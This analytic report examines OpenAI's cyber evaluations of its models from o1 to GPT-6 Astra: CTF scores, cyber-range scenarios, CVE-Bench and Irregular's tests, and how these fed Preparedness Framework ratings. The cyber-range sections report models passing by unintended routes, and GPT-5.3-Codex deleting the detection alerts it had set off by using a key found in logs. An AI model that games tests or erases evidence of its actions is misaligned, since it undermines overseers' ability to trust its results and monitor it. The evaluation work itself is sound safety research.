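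OpenAI gave no numerical CTF threshold in any system card from o1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers can't check whether it moved the threshold as models improved. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) does give a threshold for a biology test about errors in laboratory protocols. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. It reported no human scores for its CTF challenges, so readers have no similar reference point for them.

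### Ratings from o1 to GPT-5

The scores below are for tests without browsing. The last two rows use the harder challenges that OpenAI introduced in July 2025.

| Model | Professional score | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | 21% | Low |
| Deep research | 47% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | Low |
| o4-mini | 41% | Below High |
| o3 | 59% | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
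| GPT-5 | 27% | Below High |

Deep research is the only model in this record that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. Published solutions inflated its score with browsing, but the rating doesn't depend on them, since its 47% without browsing was more than double o3-mini's score. GPT-4.5 came out two days later and got a Low rating even though it had beaten o1 on both easier tiers, which is consistent with OpenAI giving the professional tier the most weight.

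If OpenAI required a fixed minimum score on the professional tier for a Medium rating, that minimum was above 21% and no higher than 47%, or 70% if OpenAI counted the results with browsing. OpenAI may not have had a fixed minimum, since the Safety Advisory Group could consider other evidence.

The second Preparedness Framework removed the Medium level in April 2025, less than two months after OpenAI had given deep research that rating. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI only had to decide whether they had reached High. It concluded that they did not "sufficiently succeed" on professional challenges. It didn't define "sufficiently", but o3's score of 59% evidently wasn't enough.

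"Below High" covers both Low and Medium, so o3's rating doesn't mean OpenAI considered it less capable than deep research, and GPT-5's rating doesn't show whether OpenAI thought the model had improved on o3.

A fixed threshold of, say, 70% would have been much harder to reach in August 2025 than in April because the new set of challenges was more difficult. OpenAI didn't say whether it adjusted its threshold for the new set.

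### Professional scores on the revised set

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI gave its CTF section the heading "Capture-the-flag (professional)". It then used the same tier for the next models. For the last three, it plotted the scores in charts without giving the figures in the text, but its comments narrow them down:

| Model | Date | Professional score, pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% |
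| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5.2-Codex |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Above 76%, the best so far |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Equal to GPT-5.2-Codex |

These scores form one series only if the test stayed the same:

- **Tier.** This matches. OpenAI didn't name the tier when it quoted GPT-5's 27%, but in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) it described a sharp jump on its professional test "starting with GPT-5-Codex", which fits a rise from 27% to 50%.
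- **Challenges.** These probably match. When OpenAI listed its changes to the cyber tests in the GPT-5.2-Codex card, the July 2025 revision was the only change to the CTF set.
- **Attempts.** These match, with 16 rollouts for each challenge and a pass@12 score.
- **Harness.** This changed in at least one important way. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work across several context windows, and GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex could do so too.

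The series is therefore a reasonable record of what each model could do with the setup OpenAI gave it. It is a less suitable measure of how much the models' hacking skill improved, because part of the rise in scores came from letting them work longer.

These scores are easy to confuse with those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which lists 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2 under "Cybersecurity Capture The Flag Challenges". OpenAI did not specify the tier or the number of attempts for that second set.

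These figures can't belong to the pass@12 series. If they did, GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored almost nine points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex the strongest model so far on the professional tier. GPT-5.3-Codex would also have scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, reports matching scores for the two models.

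The announcement may give pass@1 scores, which would mean that GPT-5.3-Codex solved about the same share of challenges as GPT-5.2-Codex when given twelve attempts at each, but was more likely to succeed on any single attempt. Different challenges or settings could also explain the figures.

### Where the threshold for High probably lay

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's CTF performance was strong but did not reach its threshold for potentially High capability. It said the same of GPT-5.2 Thinking in December. The GPT-5.2-Codex card omits that sentence from its CTF section and bases its case against a High rating on the model's lack of consistency.

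GPT-5.3-Codex then became the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. Its professional CTF score was the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's, so the earlier model must have passed the CTF threshold too, unless OpenAI had since lowered the threshold. The threshold was therefore probably above 76% and no higher than the two models' shared score.

It follows that the professional score probably didn't decide which of the two models OpenAI treated as High.

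### How much came from several context windows

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to work across several context windows, using a process it calls compaction. When a long attempt fills one window, the model condenses its work so far and continues in a new one.

Compaction is especially useful for hacking challenges because a model may try dozens of approaches, and a single scan or crash log can run to thousands of lines. Without compaction, the model can run out of context and fail, even if it would have found the flaw with its next few commands.

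OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with up to ten context windows and named the model's ability to handle long tasks as a primary cause of its better cyber results. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the same model with one window, so there is no direct measure of the effect.

Irregular's results for the model suggest that the effect was large. Its testers had the software needed for compaction but too little time to experiment with it much, so they didn't make full use of it:

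| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 29 of 41 | 26 of 41 |

The newer model led GPT-5 by 49 points on OpenAI's professional tier but did slightly worse on Irregular's challenges. The two evaluations used different challenges as well as different setups, so compaction may not explain all of the contrast.

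A month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction. These are its average success rates for the two Codex models:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without full compaction | GPT-5.2-Codex, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 37% | 79% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 41% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 43% | 49% |

Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex a harder test, with only medium and hard challenges. The model was also newer, and Irregular used a high reasoning setting and allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge. But OpenAI found only an "incremental improvement" between the two models on CVE-Bench, its test with real web vulnerabilities, where both could use several windows. A small improvement in the model seems unlikely to double the success rate in two of Irregular's three categories, so the better setup probably explains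 much of the difference.

Compaction can't explain the whole rise from 27% to 76%, because GPT-5-Codex reached 50% before OpenAI introduced compaction. Those first 23 points more likely came from GPT-5-Codex's extra training on programming tasks. Compaction may account for most of the remaining 26.

The 76% score is still the right one to use for a risk rating, because OpenAI sold the model with compaction and an attacker would have had it too. The cause of the gain matters more for a forecast, because giving models more room to work won't help much once they can work for as long as a challenge requires.

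### The December 2025 statement

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI cited the rise from 27% to 76% as an example of how quickly its models' cyber capabilities were improving. It expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. It mentioned neither the tier nor the twelve attempts, so a reader could easily have taken 76% as the success rate of a single attempt.

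OpenAI also said, more concretely, that a model would qualify as High if it could develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. The assistance criterion seems looser than the framework's criterion of removing bottlenecks to cyber operations. It is also further from what a CTF score measures, because the model works on the challenges alone.

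The score could not have kept rising at that rate, because it had gained 49 points in three months and had only 24 left to gain. Eight days later, OpenAI reported what it called a third "large jump" with GPT-5.2-Codex, but it found no material change with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The models may still have been improving, because a test may not detect further progress when scores are this close to the maximum.

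The rise was a good enough reason to prepare, since it only had to show that the next model might be dangerous. Safeguards take time to build, and OpenAI would have had a serious problem if a model had reached High before they were ready. In the GPT-5.2 card, also from December, OpenAI wrote that those models had no "plausible chance" of reaching High. That doesn't conflict with planning for the possibility, since the planning had to come before the test results. Two months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex.

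The rise in scores was weaker evidence about actual attacks. Allan Liska, a threat intelligence analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told SC Media that it was "important to not overhype the threats" from AI models, although he saw AI capabilities and attackers' use of them increasing. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) emphasised that models could work alone for longer, which could make brute-force attacks easier. Such attacks also generate a lot of activity that defenders can notice, but a CTF challenge has no defenders.

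### From a professional score to a real attack

Anyone who treats 76% as a measure of danger relies on an argument roughly like this:

1. The model solves most professional challenges at least once in twelve attempts.
2. A model that can do this has professional-level skill at finding and exploiting flaws.
3. The skill carries over from contest challenges to real software.
4. A model with that skill can combine exploits into a complete attack.
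5. It can do so reliably enough to cause severe harm before defenders stop it.
6. The model therefore has High cyber capability.

OpenAI doesn't endorse the whole argument. It analyzed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required advanced exploits, automation of the attack from start to finish, and consistency. It uses the CTF test mainly as evidence about exploits.

The score is genuine. Some solves may be due to luck or faults in the test environment, but a 49-point rise is much too large for luck alone. OpenAI treats the scores as lower bounds.

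Scores on professional challenges may not measure professional skill, because the label rests on one expert's judgement and shortcuts can make a challenge easier than its label suggests. Newer models may also have trained on more write-ups of these public challenges, so the risk of contamination grows as the set ages. OpenAI's safeguards are its rule on non-trivial exploitation and its choice of more recent challenges in July 2025. The rule makes it harder to succeed with a textbook trick, but it doesn't prevent a model from remembering a published solution.

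**The skill carries over to real software.** Players in a contest know that there is a flaw and that someone has found a way to exploit it, but neither is certain with real software. OpenAI cites a case from December 2025 as evidence that its models can help find real flaws. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

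He first asked the model to examine the patch and identify the flaw it fixed, but neither this nor many further prompts worked. He then guided it through the steps a security researcher normally takes, including setting up a test system, looking for ways in and feeding the software malformed data. The model came across unexpected behaviour, which led within a week to the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

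The case is good evidence that the model's skills are useful outside contests. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do alone, because its unguided attempts failed and an expert chose the method that worked. It is also a single success that OpenAI selected for a product announcement.

The weakest step in getting from professional-tier scores to a risk rating is assuming that a model able to exploit individual vulnerabilities can also carry out a full attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports an average success rate of 80% on separate vulnerability tasks, but the model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. It could perform many of the techniques but couldn't reliably chain them without human guidance.

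OpenAI accepts this objection. It wrote that CTF tests cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills", and it uses cyber ranges to test longer operations.

Pass@12 is a poor measure of how reliably a model can carry out an attack. OpenAI agrees here too, and measures consistency with pass@1 on CVE-Bench instead. It considers even occasional mistakes incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High, if they form a consistent pattern. If the CTF scores in the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement are also pass@1, that model failed more than a fifth of its attempts on average.

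A high professional score is therefore evidence that a model is good at finding and exploiting flaws, but most of the evidence for a High rating has to come from other tests.

### Using a low score to rule out High

OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three of its cyber tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. By that standard, a model must do well on the professional tier to be rated High, but that result alone isn't enough.

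The scores are lower bounds, so a low score supports a low risk rating only if the test brings out most of what the model can do. The 2025 results cast doubt on that: GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and a version with further training scored 50% in September. If GPT-5's problem was mainly persistence and tool use, its low score was poor evidence that it lacked the underlying skill.

OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten context windows. For biology, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a cautious model doesn't appear incapable. It didn't say whether it does the same for CTF challenges.

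OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed all three tests, but didn't claim that the results proved the model was High. This is consistent with passing being "necessary but not sufficient". OpenAI calls the test limits "canary thresholds", meaning early warnings, and once a model has passed all of them, the tests can no longer rule out High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex describes the rating as conservative and finds the model materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

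When the Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also advised OpenAI's leadership to make the cyber tests harder and to ensure that outside testers could bring out the models' full abilities. It suggested considering ways of assessing cyber harm beyond the framework's two routes to High.

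## Cyber ranges and CVE-Bench beside the capture-the-flag score

OpenAI had doubts about CTF challenges well before it narrowed its reporting to the professional tier. In February 2025, when it rated deep research Medium, it listed what real cyber operations require and wrote that most CTF challenges represent only a small part of one item. Over the following year it added a cyber range and CVE-Bench. These, more than the CTF score, seem to have led to its first High rating.

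### What CTF challenges leave out

| What a real operation involves | In a CTF challenge | In OpenAI's cyber range by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several vulnerabilities over a long sequence | A single task with a linear path | Yes, in most scenarios |
| Working under constraints, such as defences and network restrictions | Little or no risk | In a few scenarios |
| Using context to decide what to do next | Clear guidance, including a hint | Yes |
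| Telling important weaknesses from unimportant ones | The player knows that there is a flaw to find | A little, because the networks contain few distractions |

The bakery challenge has all of these gaps. A real bakery's network might also include a till, a payroll system and an abandoned blog, each with flaws that don't help the attacker. Someone might also notice a stranger trying order numbers.

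OpenAI planned three remedies: adding to its CTF library, writing small challenges that each imitate one attacker behaviour from MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of such behaviours), and building a cyber range. It had a range running by April 2025. It renewed the CTF library in July, adding and removing challenges, but its description of the set as "over 100" challenges doesn't show whether the library grew. OpenAI reported no separate set of ATT&CK challenges in its cards up to GPT-5.3-Codex.

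### The first two scenarios

In a cyber range, the model gets a goal and access to one machine on an emulated network. It has to explore the network, make a plan and combine several weaknesses to reach the goal.

OpenAI started with two scenarios. Online Retailer imitates a small shop's network, and the goal is to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. Each step uses a known technique, but the model has to find the weaknesses and work out the order in which to use them. Simple Privilege Escalation has only two machines. (Privilege escalation means turning limited access to a computer into fuller control of it.) OpenAI considered this scenario closer to a CTF challenge than to a network exercise, and included it because a model should be able to solve it before Online Retailer.

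OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help:

| Help | Measure | Online Retailer | Simple Privilege Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the goal and a login key | Pass@12 | No model solved it | No model solved it |
| Hints, in the form of a rough plan | Pass@12 | No model solved it | No model solved it |
| Partial solver code | Pass@1 | o3 and o4-mini solved it fairly reliably | o3 and o4-mini solved it reliably, and o1 and o3-mini could also solve it |

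So o3, which solved 59% of the professional CTF challenges, couldn't complete even the two-machine scenario by itself.

OpenAI also recorded which intermediate milestones the models reached. On Online Retailer, o3 and o4-mini didn't get very far unaided but got much further with hints, which identified the relevant parts of the network and roughly what order to approach them in. That suggests they had trouble working out where to apply their skills. Lack of technique also held them back, because even with hints they got stuck when they had to run their own code on the shop's web server.

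On the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but didn't carry out the final exploit properly. OpenAI cautioned that the milestones were only a rough measure, because it couldn't detect some necessary steps automatically.

### Five scenarios in August 2025

For GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the cyber range to five scenarios, four "light" and one "medium". A light scenario requires either deep skill in one kind of attack or shallow skill in many, while a medium one requires deep skill and a more complicated chain of steps. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times and stopped giving models solver code because it had made the task too easy.

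| Model | Unaided | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | Slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking |
| ChatGPT agent | Simple Privilege Escalation, once in 30 trials | Better than gpt-5-thinking on the light scenarios |
| gpt-5-thinking | None | Two light scenarios, infrequently |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Simple Privilege Escalation, twice in 30 trials | Simple Privilege Escalation consistently, two other light scenarios a few times, and Online Retailer |

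gpt-5-thinking-mini was the first model to solve Online Retailer, though only with hints. Its two unaided successes on Simple Privilege Escalation come to about 7% on pass@1 and 65% on pass@12. OpenAI judged the result technically impressive but not a sign of significant cyber risk, because that scenario requires little depth and the model needed a lot of help with the others.

The range thus showed a difference between the two GPT-5 models that their nearly equal CTF scores had missed.

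### Pass rates from different sets of scenarios

In November 2025, OpenAI changed the scoring so that a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. The later tables show one result per scenario, with no separate results for runs with hints.

Under this scoring, a model with only a 10% chance of success on each trial would pass a scenario 81% of the time. A pass therefore shows that a model can complete the attack, but not how reliably it can do so.

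OpenAI listed nine scenarios in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card but left one out of the scoring while it reconfigured the suite. Of the remaining eight, the model passed six, got a "partial" on one and failed one. OpenAI also gave results for earlier models on four of the older scenarios. GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. The two Codex models also made large gains on the professional CTF tier.

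A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) listed 11 scenarios, including the one that had been missing and two new ones. By February 2026 there were 15. The percentages changed a good deal between those two cards, even for models whose results on the older scenarios stayed the same:

| Model | Pass rate in December (11 scenarios) | Passes on the same 11 in February | Passes on the 4 new scenarios | Pass rate in February (15 scenarios) |
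|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8% | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 63.6% | 7 | Assumed 0 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not yet released | 10 | 2 | 80% |

On the same 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 60%. The older model's rate was 81.8% in the card where it first appears in this table, and it fell only because OpenAI added four scenarios that the model couldn't solve. Comparing the rates from each model's first card would therefore make GPT-5.3-Codex look slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

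The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is a lower bound. OpenAI later explained that it had not fully tested the model on the newest scenarios and counted them as failures because other testing suggested the model was unlikely to pass them.

The models also ranked differently on the range than on the CTF test. GPT-5.2-Codex was stronger than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on professional challenges but passed one fewer range scenario. It failed two that the older model passed, and passed one that the older model failed. With such lenient scoring and so few scenarios, luck could explain a gap of one, so the range is more useful for detecting large improvements than for ranking similar models.

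### Passing by an unintended route

The Leaked Token scenario shows how much the range results can depend on what counts as a pass. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got its "partial" in November because it had used an unintended misconfiguration. In the December table, its result was a fail, while GPT-5.2-Codex got a full pass even though it had also used an unintended route.

OpenAI then fixed the scenario, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. GPT-5.2-Codex kept its pass in the February table, although OpenAI wrote alongside it that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve Leaked Token. The table is probably right, since it agrees with the December card. If Leaked Token had counted as a fail for GPT-5.2-Codex, its pass rate on the 15 scenarios would have been 47% instead of 53%.

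GPT-5.3-Codex also found unintended routes in two scenarios by discovering secrets in the test system's logs. OpenAI closed both gaps and reran the scenarios. The model then solved one as intended and failed the other, which required it to avoid setting off a detection system.

There is a good case for giving credit for these shortcuts, because real networks also have misconfigurations that an attacker would use, but a shortcut can let the model skip the skill that the scenario is meant to test. In the detection scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, then used a key from a log to delete them. That is a worrying ability, but it doesn't show that the model could have evaded the detection system. In February, OpenAI repaired the scenario and ran it again but still described the shortcut, so readers can see both what the model did and how it performed once the shortcut was gone.

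### CVE-Bench as a test of consistency

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in free and open-source web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of known security flaws. OpenAI first used the benchmark in November 2025 to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The model attacks an application in a sealed-off environment. OpenAI used the benchmark's "zero-day" setting, in which the model gets a general description of the task but not of the flaw. OpenAI also withheld the source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. The name "zero-day" is a little misleading because these flaws are already public, and a model's training data could have included descriptions of some of them.

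OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the other six to its systems. This could affect comparisons with results on the full benchmark, since a score of 90% on 34 challenges could mean anywhere from about 77% to 92% on all 40.

The scores are pass@1. For GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI averaged over three attempts at each challenge. The last column shows how often a model would succeed at five challenges in a row if every attempt had the same chance:

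| Model | CVE-Bench score | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 80% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 59% |

OpenAI measures consistency because a model that succeeds on most attempts finds vulnerabilities more cheaply and may be harder to detect, since some defences work by detecting large numbers of attempts. The professional CTF score doesn't measure consistency, because it is a pass@12 score.

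Pass@1 is an imperfect measure of consistency too. A model could score about 90% by succeeding on nine out of ten attempts at every challenge, or by always solving 31 of the 34 challenges and never solving the other three. The second model would be perfectly consistent, but on a narrower range of flaws. OpenAI's interpretation is still reasonable, because its experts considered these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. When a strong model misses one, inconsistency is a more likely cause than lack of skill. Results for each challenge would show how often that was true.

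CVE-Bench also covers only web applications. OpenAI notes that flaws in operating systems, including their kernels, are more broadly useful to attackers.

### What a pass or a failure shows

From November 2025, OpenAI matched its three tests to the three skills it had identified in severe past incidents: the professional CTF tier to finding and exploiting flaws, the range to automating an attack from start to finish, and CVE-Bench to consistency. Its rule was that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for High cyber capability. In logical terms:

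| Result | What follows if the rule is true | How OpenAI rated such models |
|---|---|---|
| The model falls short on at least one test | It doesn't have High capability | Below High: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex |
| The model excels on all three | It may or may not have High capability | Treated as High: GPT-5.3-Codex |

A failure therefore implies more than a pass, because it clears the model. Under the rule, one weak result would outweigh two excellent ones, though the Safety Advisory Group also considered other evidence.

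High scores on all three evaluations are not sufficient to show that a model could succeed against a company that was watching its network. CTF challenges have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers one class of software, and the range has few distractions and no defenders who might discover the model and stop it.

The "necessary" half needs a separate defence, because the limitations that OpenAI lists only show that a pass is weak evidence. OpenAI's support for it is the analysis of past incidents. There are a few problems with relying on that:

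- **The threshold offers two routes.** A model that was brilliant at finding flaws but bad at moving through a network could reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, yet still fail the range. OpenAI's reply is that severe incidents by either route required all three skills. But a human team could supply the skills the model lacked, and the model would still have removed a bottleneck.
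- **The tests are narrower than the skills.** A model could be inconsistent on web applications and dependable on operating systems.
- **A capable model can fail by accident.** Suppose a model with High capability had a 95% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would fail at least one of them 14% of the time. Poor elicitation would make this more likely.

So a narrow failure on one test shouldn't count for much as evidence against High.

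### Should excelling at every test count as High?

One objection to the rule is that a model that excels at every available test should count as at least High, and that OpenAI needs harder tests if it thinks such a model might still be below High. To an outsider, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks like such a model, because it scored 76% on the professional tier and 80% on CVE-Bench, and passed seven of the eight range scenarios if the partial result counts.

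OpenAI disagreed that the model had excelled, writing that its CTF and CVE-Bench scores were both strong but below the company's thresholds for potentially High capability. OpenAI didn't publish those thresholds, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had set them sensibly or just above the latest model's scores.

The objection is persuasive as advice for acting under uncertainty. If a company can't use its tests to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one, it is safer to err by treating the model as dangerous. The objection is less persuasive as a claim about the model's capability, because excellent scores on tests without defenders don't show that a model could beat defenders.

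In practice, OpenAI came close to accepting both parts of the objection. In November, its Safety Advisory Group asked for harder tests, and OpenAI added six range scenarios over the next three months. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, OpenAI considered that enough to apply the precautions of a High rating, but not enough to draw a firm conclusion about the model's capability.

### The first High rating

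OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

The three tests contributed very unequally to the change from GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
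|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF tier | Above 76% | The same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, which suggests that CVE-Bench was the test it had failed. If OpenAI used a fixed threshold there, it was above 87% and no higher than 90%. Three attempts at each of 34 challenges make 102 attempts, so the two scores correspond to about 89 and 92 successes. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, luck alone would typically move a score by about three percentage points. OpenAI called the two results comparable.

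Three extra successes are poor grounds for changing a risk rating. The range provides much better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable than the models before it. It passed three scenarios that no earlier model had solved, and OpenAI's description of them shows what they added to a CTF score:

The Binary Exploitation scenario involves reverse engineering, which is also a CTF category. In a CTF challenge, the player receives a program and knows that the task is to analyse it. Here the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and work out its weakness before attacking the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help.

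**Medium Command and Control.** The attack is fairly simple in principle, but the model has to control a machine through an unstable connection. It must test which channels work, wait, and recover when one fails, which takes patience and organisation more than security knowledge.

OpenAI designed the Firewall Evasion scenario around a vulnerability from 2025 and had meant to let models look it up online, but ran the test without browsing. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw by probing the service.

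As well as Leaked Token, the model failed the scenario with the detection system and one that required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. OpenAI considered these last two among the hardest scenarios for evading defences and attacking infrastructure. A model would probably need both skills to perform well against the "reasonably hardened targets" described in the High threshold, so these failures support OpenAI's decision to treat the rating as a precaution.

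In response to the rating, OpenAI began monitoring conversations for dangerous hacking requests, sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and requiring frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

The rating's requirements for internal use were less clear. OpenAI wrote that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant to require them only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust test of that ability and relied on indirect measures, so it was hard to show that a model lacked it. A cyber range scenario gives some evidence of autonomy, but only within a small network built for the test.

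### Irregular's tests and the missing skills

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show much less of an advance than OpenAI's range. OpenAI published these average success rates, including new runs of the two GPT-5.2 models:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
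| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had considered very unlikely to reach High, did at least as well in every category as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex tool but ran GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex in its own harness. The setup affects scores. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in December with a different setup and 68% in the new runs, although Irregular may also have used a different selection of challenges.

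GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes stopped early, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular restarted it when that happened. The scores are therefore a fair guide to what the model can do when a person or a simple program tells it to continue, but they slightly overstate what it would do without that prompting.

Scores changed little in evasion, a skill that CTF challenges hardly test. Irregular reported average success rates of 51% for o3, 51% for GPT-5, 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 49% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The professional CTF score, by contrast, more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The models may have improved more at evasion than these rates show, because Irregular dropped its easy challenges for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it also raised the turn limit from 50 to 1,000 for later models, which should have helped them. The models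 probably got much better at breaking into systems but only a little better at avoiding detection.

The results also include cost, which a CTF percentage doesn't measure. According to OpenAI, Irregular spent an average of $5.90 per successful run by GPT-5.2-Codex on vulnerability challenges, $17.90 on evasion and $32.80 on network attacks, including the cost of failed runs. At these prices, an attacker could easily afford to retry, so the model's failures would matter less wherever they go unnoticed.

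Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex completed any scenarios on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage operations. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex often identified a plausible way in or the right type of vulnerability, but lost track of its reasoning over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. In its report on GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular called the difference between strong individual skills and weak performance on complete operations a "composition gap". It also cautioned that other harnesses and more elicitation might be needed to find that model's upper limit.

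GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range but none in CyScenarioBench, although both test whole operations. OpenAI's range includes several simple scenarios, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 trials. CyScenarioBench seems to be considerably harder and may resemble a real operation more closely. The 80% is still evidence of progress, because earlier models failed many of the same scenarios, but it doesn't mean the model would succeed against 80% of realistic networks.

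The US agency CAISI, which also had early access, was more impressed. OpenAI reported that CAISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open-source and proprietary software. It also said the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). This is more direct evidence than a CTF score that the model can find vulnerabilities in real software. OpenAI didn't say how many bugs there were, how serious they were or how much CAISI's experts helped.

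## What the capture-the-flag score still measured from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6

OpenAI had used the professional tier mainly to help judge whether a model might be High in cybersecurity. From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, it treated all its leading models as High or above, so the score was much less useful for that purpose. OpenAI kept reporting the tier for three more models, switched to a harder set without tiers for GPT-5.6, and dropped CTF challenges when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

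| Model (2026) | Challenges | CTF score | OpenAI's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | Professional tier | In a chart only | None on the score itself |
| GPT-5.5, April | Professional tier | In a chart only | Saturated |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Professional tier | In a chart only | Above GPT-5.4 Thinking, below GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 63 harder challenges, no tiers | 96.7% | Saturated |
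| GPT-5.6 Sol, August update | The same 63 | 97.06% | Saturated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | None | None | Test retired as saturated |

"Saturated" is OpenAI's word for a test at its ceiling.

### The 88% for GPT-5.4

Press reports said GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 88% on professional challenges. That may be right, but OpenAI plotted the score without giving the number in its text. The 88% in OpenAI's text on cybersecurity is the model's average success rate on a different test, Irregular's simulated network attacks.

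OpenAI commented that the model's cyber results closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored above 76% on the professional tier. A CTF score of 88% would be consistent with that comment, but so would 80% or 92%.

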